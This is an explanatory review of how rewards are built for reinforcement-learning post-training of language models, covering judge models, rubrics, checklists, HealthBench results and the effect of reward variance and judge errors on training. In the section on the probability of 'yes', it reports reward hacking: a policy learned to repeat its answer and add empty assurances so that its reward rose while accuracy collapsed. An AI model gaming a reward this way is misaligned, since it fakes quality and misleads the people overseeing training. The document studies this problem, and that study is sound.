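The best version of RRC took 44% longer than the scalar model and improved on the starting policy by more than twice as much. Extra judging alone doesn't explain the gain. With 3-billion-parameter judges and the same number of judge calls, the probability method scored at most 32.8, whereas counting wins scored 35.8 with anchors and 36.4 without.

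Eight votes require eight times as many judge calls but added only one to two hours, since eight copies of the judge ran in parallel while the policy continued training. It is harder to explain why the version with anchors was faster than comparing the answers with each other. Comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 calls per prompt, while comparing the answers with each other takes 28. Wang, Zhu and colleagues credit preparing the anchors in advance, but the judge still has to compare every answer with every anchor. Using anchors would reduce the number of calls only if there were three or fewer anchors.

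GPT models, not people, graded the AlpacaEval 2 answers. The test also compares each answer with a fixed competitor, much like comparing it with an anchor, so the training may have suited the test unusually well. But the policy also improved on WildBench, where a model grades answers one at a time and the best version of RRC scored 59.8, against 49.8 for the scalar reward model. A later section explains why a judge's accuracy on benchmarks is a poor guide to its usefulness in training.

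### The probability of "yes"

A generative model can also score an answer without generating any text. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) gives an evaluator model the prompt, the policy's answer and a general question such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the log probability that the evaluator's next word is "yes". Like a scalar reward model, the evaluator processes the text only once, but it needs no training on human comparisons. Developers can change what the reward measures by changing the question.

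With several questions, the reward is a weighted sum:

r = w₁ ln p₁ + w₂ ln p₂ + …

where p₁ is the probability of "yes" to the first question and w₁ is its weight. Suppose the questions about the blood-pressure explanation are whether it is accurate and whether a patient would understand it, with equal weights of 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 give a reward of −0.80, while 0.7 and 0.7 give −0.71. The averages are equal, but the logarithm favours the more balanced answer.

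Rentschler and Roberts first tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was both the policy and the evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when trained with the correct answers. Some of this rise may come from learning to put the final answer in the required format. Using a frozen copy of the model as the evaluator made little difference.

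When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer many times and add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the judgements of four models didn't prevent the collapse, because the policy found phrases that most of them accepted.

A small number of known answers worked much better. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator had the correct answer for 10% of the training prompts, and declined only slightly with 1%. Empty assurances don't help the policy on those prompts, because the evaluator can check its answer against the correct one. This is encouraging for developers with little expert time, but open-ended prompts have no correct answer. Developers would have to give the evaluator something else, such as a doctor's comments on an explanation, and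 Rentschler and Roberts didn't test this.

The method can also reward qualities that an answer key can't measure. In another experiment, policies saw the correct answer beside each problem during training, but a randomly chosen answer at test time. Policies trained with the answer key, or with the question about correctness, had learned to justify whatever answer they saw. Rentschler and Roberts then trained a policy with a question about whether the solution leads logically from the problem to its answer, even if that answer is wrong. This policy mostly ignored the false answers and solved over 80% of the problems.

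Another experiment tested faithfulness to a source text, using passages that contradict common knowledge. The untrained model answered 28.2% of the questions according to the passage. Training on other reading tasks with exact matching raised this to 61.8%, and adding to the reward a question about whether the passage supports the answer raised it to 70.4%. However, average accuracy on the kinds of reading tasks used in training was lower with the added question (57.0%) than without it (62.1%). The combined reward still used reference answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the question would work alone. None of these experiments covered long-form writing.

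### What developers of open models report

Two technical reports from 2026 describe using generative judges to train large open-weight models. *DeepSeek-V4* states that its developers no longer use scalar reward models for hard-to-verify tasks. Instead, the policy also acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning on prompts with written criteria improves its judging and writing together. The developers say this makes the scores highly robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks.

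*DeepSeek-V4* gives no figures for these claims. Soft-SVeRL's experiments showed that a policy can become a more lenient judge when the same parameters are used for writing and grading. Training the model directly on judging could counteract this if the training includes enough human verdicts, but *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't report how many it used.

The judge's scores also affect the released model only indirectly. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding. It then trains the final model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text that the final model generates, which doesn't require a reward function.

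*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a separate judge for non-verifiable prompts. The judge compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. This resembles RRC with a single anchor, except that the judge's confidence affects the reward. The judge starts as a copy of the instruction-trained model and then learns from human-style preference pairs using a Bradley-Terry-like loss.

The pairs come from what *Step 3.5 Flash* calls curated preference data. To stop answers from growing longer during training, the developers reduce the reward for excessive length by lowering the judge's confidence score. In a comparison over 200 training steps, adding a component called MetaRM to the judge improved the policy's results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. For research reports, the developers use a different judge, which marks each rubric item as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

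## What changes when the judge is given a rubric?

With a rubric, someone decides in advance what matters and how much, so the judge only has to check each point. Without one, a judge scoring an explanation of blood pressure out of ten has to decide what matters, check each point and weigh the results, and it may do this differently for every answer.

Rubrics come from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric grades several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. Most of the rubrics below are atomic.

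### From verdicts to a reward

The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is that criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria a prompt has. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that code can check.

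A doctor might write the following rubric for the blood-pressure prompt and have a program check the word limit. The labels and weights follow *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A pitfall is a common mistake, worded so that avoiding it earns credit.

| Criterion | Label and weight | Answer full of medical terms | Plain answer with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the reading is higher than normal | Essential, 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
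| Avoids calling the reading an emergency | Pitfall, 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises a repeat measurement | Important, 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says what each figure measures | Important, 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses only words that a patient would know | Optional, 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 3.3 / 3.6 = 0.92 | 2.9 / 3.6 = 0.81 |

Both answers scored 7 out of 10 in the first section. With the rubric, they get different scores, and the verdicts show where each fell short. But which answer scores higher depends on the weights. A doctor who thinks advice is useless if the patient can't understand it might swap the weights for advice and plain words, which would reverse the two scores.

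A weighted sum also lets small merits make up for a serious error. An answer that wrongly tells the patient the reading is normal still scores 1.9 / 3.6 = 0.53 if it is calm, uses plain words and explains the two figures correctly. Gunjal and colleagues tell the models writing their medical rubrics that an answer is invalid if it misses an essential criterion, but the sum doesn't enforce this.

Partial credit helps by producing fewer tied groups. If a judge only accepts or rejects answers and accepts 10% of them, all eight answers in a group get the same verdict 43% of the time, according to Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. When they trained a model to rewrite search queries, only 6.5% of groups had unequal scores with a pass-or-fail reward, compared with 44% with a reward that combined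 a rubric and a graded measure of the search results.

### HealthBench

Many experiments with rubrics use HealthBench, which contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. The rubrics have about 48,000 criteria in total, weighted by clinical importance. Some criteria subtract points for harmful content. A judge model checks the criteria, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the points available.

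HealthBench includes both prompts and rubrics, so some researchers train on one part of it and test on another. Others train on different medical questions and use HealthBench only for testing. The second design is a harder test because the policy was never rewarded using rubrics written by the same physicians.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues used both designs. For their main experiments, they gathered about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions with reference answers. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, both using the reference answers. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a small commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, judged them.

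They compared two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and code computes the weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, with its labels, and gives the answer one mark from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. It needs only one judge call per answer, and it lets the judge fail an answer for one dangerous error, which the weighted sum can't do. However, the judge again decides how to weigh the criteria, and developers don't get a verdict on each criterion.

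Gunjal and colleagues (ICLR 2026) mainly compared implicit aggregation with the same judge giving a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Implicit aggregation did better by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

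In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
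| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Gunjal and colleagues say that even the weakest rubric method significantly outperforms scoring with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Compared with scoring with neither, a reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone 8.1, and a rubric based on a reference answer 12.0. Much of the benefit therefore comes from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether through a rubric or a reference answer.

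The weights made little difference. In another comparison on the same test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Developers may gain more from a complete list of criteria than from careful weighting.

Gunjal and colleagues also conclude that rubrics help smaller judges most. They trained policies with four judges and scored the results:

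| Judge | With a rubric | Mark out of ten | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% | 0.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% | 4.7 |

The smallest Qwen judge gained the most from a rubric, but the next smallest gained almost nothing, so the training results are weak evidence that rubrics help smaller judges more. A test without training provides better evidence. Judges compared about 3,000 clinician-approved answers with deliberately worsened versions, and rubrics improved accuracy at every judge size, especially for small judges. This test probably favours rubrics, because a model made many of the worse answers by removing the kind of thing a rubric lists, such as a safety warning.

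### Checklists written from flawed answers

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to ordinary chat requests. Its method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), uses 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A checklist here is a rubric of yes-or-no questions, each weighted from 0 to 100.

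A model asked to turn an instruction into a checklist tends to repeat the instruction. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore had four small models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer each instruction first. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then read these answers, which varied in quality, and listed the ways an answer could fail. For the blood-pressure prompt, if a weak answer gives only one of the two figures, the larger model could add a question about whether the text explains both. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints, the share of answers that met every constraint was 75.3% after training with these checklists and 72.8% with checklists written from the instruction alone. On another benchmark, InFoBench, the two kinds of checklist worked equally well.

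The scoring has four steps:

1. The policy writes two answers to each prompt.
2. The 72-billion-parameter model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on every checklist item. It does this 25 times, and the system averages the scores.
3. If code can check an item exactly, such as whether a word appears, a program gives 0 or 100, and the system averages this with the judge's score.
4. The system computes the weighted average over the items and keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item.

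Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. DPO works offline, meaning the policy writes no new answers during training, so the judge does all its scoring beforehand. The drawback is that the scores cover only the original policy's answers, not the ones it would write as training changes it.

The table compares RLCF with two reward models and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge giving 25 overall scores without a checklist. All runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. InFoBench measures the share of requirements that answers meet. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure win rates on general requests, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

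| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with checklists (RLCF) | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The comparison with the unaided judge is the clearest evidence for checklists, because the judge and the number of samples are the same. On InFoBench, the policy improved when the judge used checklists and got worse when it didn't. A request to translate a greeting into Spanish shows how this can happen. The unaided judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments in several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. The program that checked whether the text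 was Spanish gave both 100.

The claim in the paper's title holds only for some tasks. RLCF was the only method to improve results on all five benchmarks that Viswanathan and colleagues used, and its advantage was largest where the instructions contained explicit constraints. On AlpacaEval, both reward models did better than RLCF, with Skywork gaining 5.3 points to RLCF's 0.9. People asking for general help often care about qualities that no instruction mentions, and a reward model can learn these from human choices.

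The instruction-tuned model scored 75.3 on FollowBench with both code and the judge, compared with 73.8 with the judge alone and 73.6 with code alone. But for a base model, leaving out the code raised the score from 51.7 to 55.3.

Scoring took by far the most time, at 92 hours with 25 samples per item on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, compared with about 3 hours for training. Ten samples took 72 hours, five took 40 and three took 32. The time falls more slowly than the number of samples, probably because the judge processes each answer only once. On InFoBench and IFEval, fewer samples worked about as well. On FollowBench, the gains became less consistent with fewer than 25, particularly for constraints on content and situation. Developers could therefore try five samples first and draw more only for criteria where the judge's scores vary widely.

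### Who writes the rubrics?

A rubric has to be written before the judge can use it, which is extra work compared with asking for a mark out of ten. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that developers generally need a rubric for each prompt, so the work adds up even when models do the writing.

*Autorubric* (2026) describes a small run in which this fixed cost outweighs the cost of judging. Its dataset has 402 prompts, with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each. Training a 4-billion-parameter policy for 50 steps produced about 12,800 answers, and judging them with Gemini 3 Flash cost about $12. If experts needed two minutes per criterion, the nearly 3,000 criteria would take them about 100 hours.

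Experts write a rubric only once per prompt, as they do a reference answer, so it takes much less of their time than grading every answer. At the same rate, a rubric with eight criteria takes 16 minutes to write, about as long as grading the eight answers from a single round of GRPO.

Models can write rubrics for far less money than experts, but they write better ones when given expert material. In the HealthBench experiment above, rubrics that models wrote from reference answers worked as well as the physicians' rubrics. Clinicians had approved many of those answers, so experts spent their time on answers instead of criteria. The reference made more difference than the choice of model. Without references, rubrics from six different models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. Adding references raised the score for o3-mini's rubrics from 32.4% to 35.9%.

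Experts can also revise a rubric drafted by a model. *RUBAS* (2026), which uses rubrics to train agents to act safely, compared human-revised rubrics with model-written ones on 200 training examples. The revised rubrics were generally stricter, which suggests that the models' criteria were too vague or too easy to meet. If so, model-written rubrics err mainly by giving undeserved credit, and experts with little time should check for that first.

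When every prompt sets the same task, one rubric may be enough. Bansal and colleagues trained a query rewriter on general-knowledge questions. Before training, they asked experts to grade about 100 rewritten queries and explain their grades, turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, and checked the rubric's scores against expert labels. The resulting reward improved two measures of search quality by up to 6% and 6.7% over pass-or-fail rewards. What makes a good answer to a patient depends much more on the question, so four fixed criteria would probably miss a lot.

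### Splitting and filtering criteria

A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often GPT-4o picked the better of two answers on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with rubrics it wrote from the prompt alone. General criteria such as "is accurate and clear" fit almost any answer, so they do little to distinguish two good ones.

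Recursive rubric decomposition (RRD) starts by showing a model the prompt and eight sample answers. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. "Explains the reading" might become "says what the upper figure measures" and "says what the lower figure measures". RRD then discards criteria that repeat existing ones, and criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. The process stops after 15 rejections. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

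The mathematics behind RRD treats each criterion as a noisy vote on which of two answers is better. Under assumptions about the noise, the probability of a wrong overall verdict is at most

exp(−Δ² / 2V)

where Δ is the weighted sum of how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better answer, and V is the variance of the weighted noise. As with repeated votes, more criteria help only if their errors are fairly independent. For equally good criteria with equal weights, Δ²/V is proportional to

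m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of criteria and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0, going from 10 criteria to 20 doubles this value. With ρ = 0.5, it rises only from 1.82 to 1.90. RRD therefore adjusts the weights so that a group of overlapping criteria doesn't dominate the score. It estimates the overlap from the criteria's scores on unlabelled answers, so it needs no human preferences.

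The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench and on PPE, a larger set of human preferences.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| RRD, adjusted weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

On JudgeBench, most of the gain over using no rubric comes from seeing sample answers. Half of these came from GPT-4o and half from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. With samples from GPT-4o alone, RRD's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 62.3%. JudgeBench includes mathematics and coding questions, so the stronger model's answers may have revealed some of the solutions. The result on PPE is better evidence for splitting and filtering, because the samples alone didn't help there.

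Shen and colleagues also trained policies on 4,000 WildChat prompts. With RRD, the reward of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose by about 150 to 160% during training, against 10 to 20% for earlier rubric methods. These percentages are hard to compare because each method measures reward with its own rubrics, and RRD selects criteria that few answers meet at first. On the hard part of HealthBench, a more informative independent test, the RRD policy did best of the methods compared, with reported gains of 16.0 points in following instructions, 12.5 in completeness and 5.5 in accuracy.

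A newer method, *Rubricon* (2026), also refines rubrics automatically. Its rubrics had an average agreement of 0.428 with human-written ones on four benchmarks, 9% higher than RRD's. But it picked the answer people preferred only 0.5 percentage points more often than the next best method.

### Fitting prompts to rubrics

Developers can also start from the rubrics and choose prompts to suit them. *Reinforcement Learning With Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a system called Rubicon, which uses a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, models or both. The paper reports that training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on just over 5,000 examples improved its results on open-ended benchmarks by 5.2%, putting it 2.4% ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

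*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares Rubicon's released model with its own method, which combines several kinds of reward. That method raised the same Qwen model's average on five benchmarks from 60.7 to 65.4, above the released model's average. The developers of the competing method ran this test, so it doesn't settle which approach is better, but it casts doubt on the need for such a large rubric bank.

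*QUBRIC* (2026) rewrites the prompts and rubrics together. A request such as "tell me about blood pressure" has so many good answers that its rubric can only be general. Adding a blood pressure reading, an audience and a word limit makes specific criteria possible. But when a model rewrites prompts without guidance, it may refer to missing material, such as an attached report. The rubric then mostly checks whether the answer declines the request.

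QUBRIC avoids this by basing each rewrite on key points from the task. In one example, the new prompt describes a security problem, and the rubric tests whether the answer includes reasoning about HIPAA, the US law that protects health records. The examples comparing joint rewriting with naive rewriting show that the criteria become more demanding, but not whether a policy learns more from them.

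### One criterion at a time

Rubric Curriculum RL, the method Motwani and colleagues used in their fiction experiment, starts training with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, or every 50 for health questions. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. With the five blood-pressure criteria, the last one added would start with a weight of 0.5, and the other four would have 0.125 each.

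A frozen copy of the original policy compares the answers in pairs on each criterion. It scores each answer by its share of wins, much like RRC. Adding criteria gradually is partly a defence against reward hacking, which a later section covers.

For health questions, Motwani and colleagues used the same 13 criteria for every prompt. The table shows the improvement over the untrained 4-billion-parameter model on HealthBench and on a subset of it where several medical professionals had confirmed each criterion.

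| Reward | Full HealthBench | Confirmed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, all criteria at once | +8.26% | +7.53% |
| Separate rubric for each conversation | +13.52% | +10.52% |
| One criterion at a time, answers scored singly | +13.40% | +23.87% |
| One criterion at a time, answers compared in pairs | +14.60% | +25.38% |

Motwani and colleagues call the fixed rubric "RaR", after Rubrics as Rewards, but Gunjal and colleagues' main method in that paper uses a rubric written for each prompt. The second row of the table is therefore the closest comparison with that method, and the lead there on the full benchmark is only about one point.

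Writing 13 shared criteria would still take much less work than writing thousands of separate rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues found that general criteria worked poorly, but theirs would fit almost any question, while these 13 were specific to health. Motwani and colleagues also derived the 13 from HealthBench's own rubrics, which physicians wrote, so the criteria may have matched the test unusually well. Developers in a field without such rubrics would have to find the right criteria themselves.

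Comparing answers in pairs requires more judgments. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 comparisons per prompt, against 104 verdicts if the judge scores each answer on its own. The extra comparisons added little for health questions, but for fiction they helped more than introducing the criteria gradually. On fiction, the trained model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons with the full method, 69.6% with pairs but all criteria at once, and 55.7% with gradual criteria but single scores. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference between health and fiction to the criteria, since a judge can check whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects without seeing another answer, but needs a comparison to say how good a plot is.

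## How accurate does a cheap reward have to be?

As the first section showed, a judge can improve the policy even if it is wrong a quarter of the time. Most benchmarks for reward models define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that a reward ranks the same way people do. Picking the reward with the highest accuracy is easy, but accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a reward works in training. In the RuscaRL experiments, for example, two judges that agreed equally well with medical experts produced policies of very different quality.

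Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, and it treats every wrongly ranked pair as equally serious. Both turn out to matter.

### Scores that are too close together

A reward has to give different scores to the answers that the policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how far apart these scores are with reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's mean score on the same prompt. The table shows two made-up reward functions for the four blood-pressure explanations.

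| Answer | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, calm and plain; advises a repeat measurement | 0.9 | 0.509 |
| Correct, but full of medical terms | 0.7 | 0.507 |
| Correct and plain, but with no advice on what to do next | 0.7 | 0.507 |
| Tells the patient that the reading is normal | 0.1 | 0.501 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0.000009 |

Rewards A and B rank the answers in the same order, so they are equally accurate. But if the update only subtracts the mean, the best answer gets an advantage of +0.3 from A and +0.003 from B.

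Razin and colleagues prove that low variance sets a minimum training time. To raise the average reward by a given amount, whether the proxy reward or true quality, training needs a time at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the average covers the training prompts and the starting policy's answers. B's variance is 10,000 times lower than A's, so its minimum is about 22 times as long. The hard part of the proof is to show that the slow start lasts. A small gradient could in principle grow quickly, but when the variance is low, the higher derivatives are small too.

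Two further theorems concern a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer. The first shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a reward that ranks every pair of answers correctly, and can be fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, as long as it scores one good answer far above the rest. The second shows that which of two rewards works better depends on the policy. A reward that singles out one excellent answer helps a policy that sometimes writes that answer, but hardly affects one that almost never does.

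To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as true quality. They fitted five new reward models to ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts.

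| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted to an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted to the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

True quality rose much more slowly with the shrunken reward than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, a fitted reward model could work better than ArmoRM. After one pass, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, one of which was designed to demonstrate the effect. In longer runs with the fitted models,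 true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

High variance doesn't help if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest increase in that model's own scores, but the model was inaccurate and true quality didn't rise to match. The best reward model also differed between starting policies.

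### What changes with GRPO

The main experiments used RLOO, which compares each answer with the others to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of their rewards. GRPO does divide by it, so A and B produce identical advantages. This division would also almost completely undo the shrinking of ArmoRM's scores. The most striking result, that a model can learn slowly from a perfectly accurate reward, would therefore probably disappear with GRPO.

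The fitted models' lead over ArmoRM might also shrink under GRPO. Razin and colleagues put all the rewards on a common scale across prompts, so a variance of 0.256 means that only about a quarter of ArmoRM's spread was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, which doesn't help training. GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt separately, which removes much of this disadvantage. Razin and colleagues used GRPO to repeat the comparison of public reward models.

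Dividing by the standard deviation solves only part of the problem, because it also magnifies the judge's noise. A judge's score for the same answer might vary by 0.005 between calls. That variation hardly matters on A's scale, but on B's it is larger than the 0.002 gap between the best answer and the next two. Similarly, Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that multiplying all the scores by a constant didn't change the results.

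Variance can also be low because good answers are rare. If a reward gives 1 to one answer in a hundred and 0 to the rest, all eight answers in a group score 0 about 92% of the time, and rescaling can't separate them. Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, is still affected by both kinds of low variance.

### Ties within a group

When all the answers in a group get the same score, the group provides no training signal, even if one answer is much better than the others. For example, if all four explanations score 0.8, each score minus the mean is 0, so every advantage is 0.

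Yes-or-no criteria make ties common. Ten criteria of equal weight allow only 11 different rewards, and a competent policy's answers tend to get only a few of them. If the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 10 instead, there are 101 possible rewards.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two measures of how often ties occur, the share of pairs within a group that have identical rewards and the share of groups in which all rewards are identical. If six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, but the policy can still learn from the group.

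They trained two small Qwen policies with two judges, using the medical and scientific questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, and a larger model graded the policies on four test sets. This gave 16 comparisons for each change to the judge's instructions. Marks from 0 to 10 produced better policies than yes-or-no verdicts in 10 of them, and fewer tied pairs in all eight training settings. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, marks produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons, even though they agreed less well with three larger models than its yes-or-no verdicts did. The two agreement figures aren't quite comparable, because the measure gives partial credit for marks.

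The table covers yes-or-no verdicts in the two settings where tie rates differed most. Both settings use the Qwen3-1.7B policy. Tie rates are for the first 80 training steps, and scores are on test questions of the same kind as the training questions.

| Questions and judge | Judge's instructions | Tied pairs | Fully tied groups | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-20B | Explain, then decide | 34.8% | 6.2% | 0.321 |
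| | Decide without explaining | 69.4% | 38.8% | 0.323 |
| | Decide, then explain | 36.2% | 8.4% | 0.325 |
| | Explain and decide, all criteria in one call | 35.9% | 6.9% | 0.323 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-3B | Explain, then decide | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.516 |
| | Decide without explaining | 38.5% | 10.3% | 0.516 |
| | Decide, then explain | 33.6% | 5.9% | 0.528 |
| | Explain and decide, all criteria in one call | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.494 |

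In medicine, the judge that didn't explain its verdicts lost nearly 39% of the groups to ties, but the policy was no worse. In science, the weaker judge lost a third of the groups to ties when it graded all the criteria at once, and the policy was clearly worse. That judge had also become more lenient, so the ties may not have been the cause. Tie rates are a useful warning because developers can log them without human labels, but they don't reliably predict the policy's quality.

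Having the judge decide first and explain afterwards gave the best policy, or a joint best one, in 12 of the 16 comparisons. This held with the weaker judge even though deciding first produced more ties than explaining first. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that explains first may write a faulty explanation and then base its decision on it.

Grading all the criteria in one call saves many calls. In these results, separate calls gave better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, but with GPT-OSS-20B, most of the differences were within the variation between repeated runs. In a smaller check with a 7-billion-parameter policy and judge, each approach did better in two of four comparisons.

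### Errors that harm, and errors that don't

Some scoring errors have almost no effect on training, and a few can even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort errors by what they do to true quality during training. In the simplest version of their model, the policy's inclination to write an answer grows at a rate equal to

probability of the answer × advantage of the answer

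so an error matters only if the policy writes the answer often enough and the score is high enough to attract it. The examples in the table apply their classes to the blood-pressure prompt.

| Error | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy learns to write it | "Your reading is normal" gets the top score |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful: training stalls around it | "Your reading is normal" scores just above average, and the policy rarely writes anything better |
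| A wrong score is below the policy's average | Usually harmless | "Your reading is normal" gets 0.3 instead of 0, when the average is 0.6 |
| A very rare answer gets a wrong score | Harmless | An explanation in Latin gets full marks |
| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Can help | A correct explanation without advice gets no credit |

The last kind of error can help, as an example using the scores from a simulation by Shang and colleagues shows. The best answer scores 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and bad ones −1. Suppose the policy writes them 1%, 92% and 7% of the time. The average score is 0.676, so the best answer has an advantage of 0.324 and the mediocre one 0.124. Multiplied by their probabilities, these give growth rates of 0.003 and 0.114. The mediocre answer grows 35 times as fast, and the best answer becomes even rarer. If the mediocre answer wrongly scores −1, the average falls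 to −0.98. The best answer then grows at a rate of 0.020 while the mediocre one shrinks, so the policy moves directly towards the best answer.

Training is faster with the wrong scores than with the correct ones, even though reward variance at the start is lower (0.04 versus 0.21), so using initial variance to predict training speed would give the wrong answer here. With the correct scores, the variance collapses later, once the policy almost always writes the mediocre answer.

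The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and answers with nothing in common, whereas real explanations overlap a lot. A policy that learns to write the correct explanation without advice has already learned most of what it needs to write the complete one. Shang and colleagues show that when the mediocre and best answers are similar, rewarding the mediocre one needn't slow training and may even be necessary.

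One experiment tested the idea with GRPO on prompts that added two exact requirements, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the policy initially met one requirement much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the stricter reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some other cases, half points worked and the stricter reward failed. Partial credit from a rubric reduces ties, but it can also lead a policy to learn only the easy criteria.

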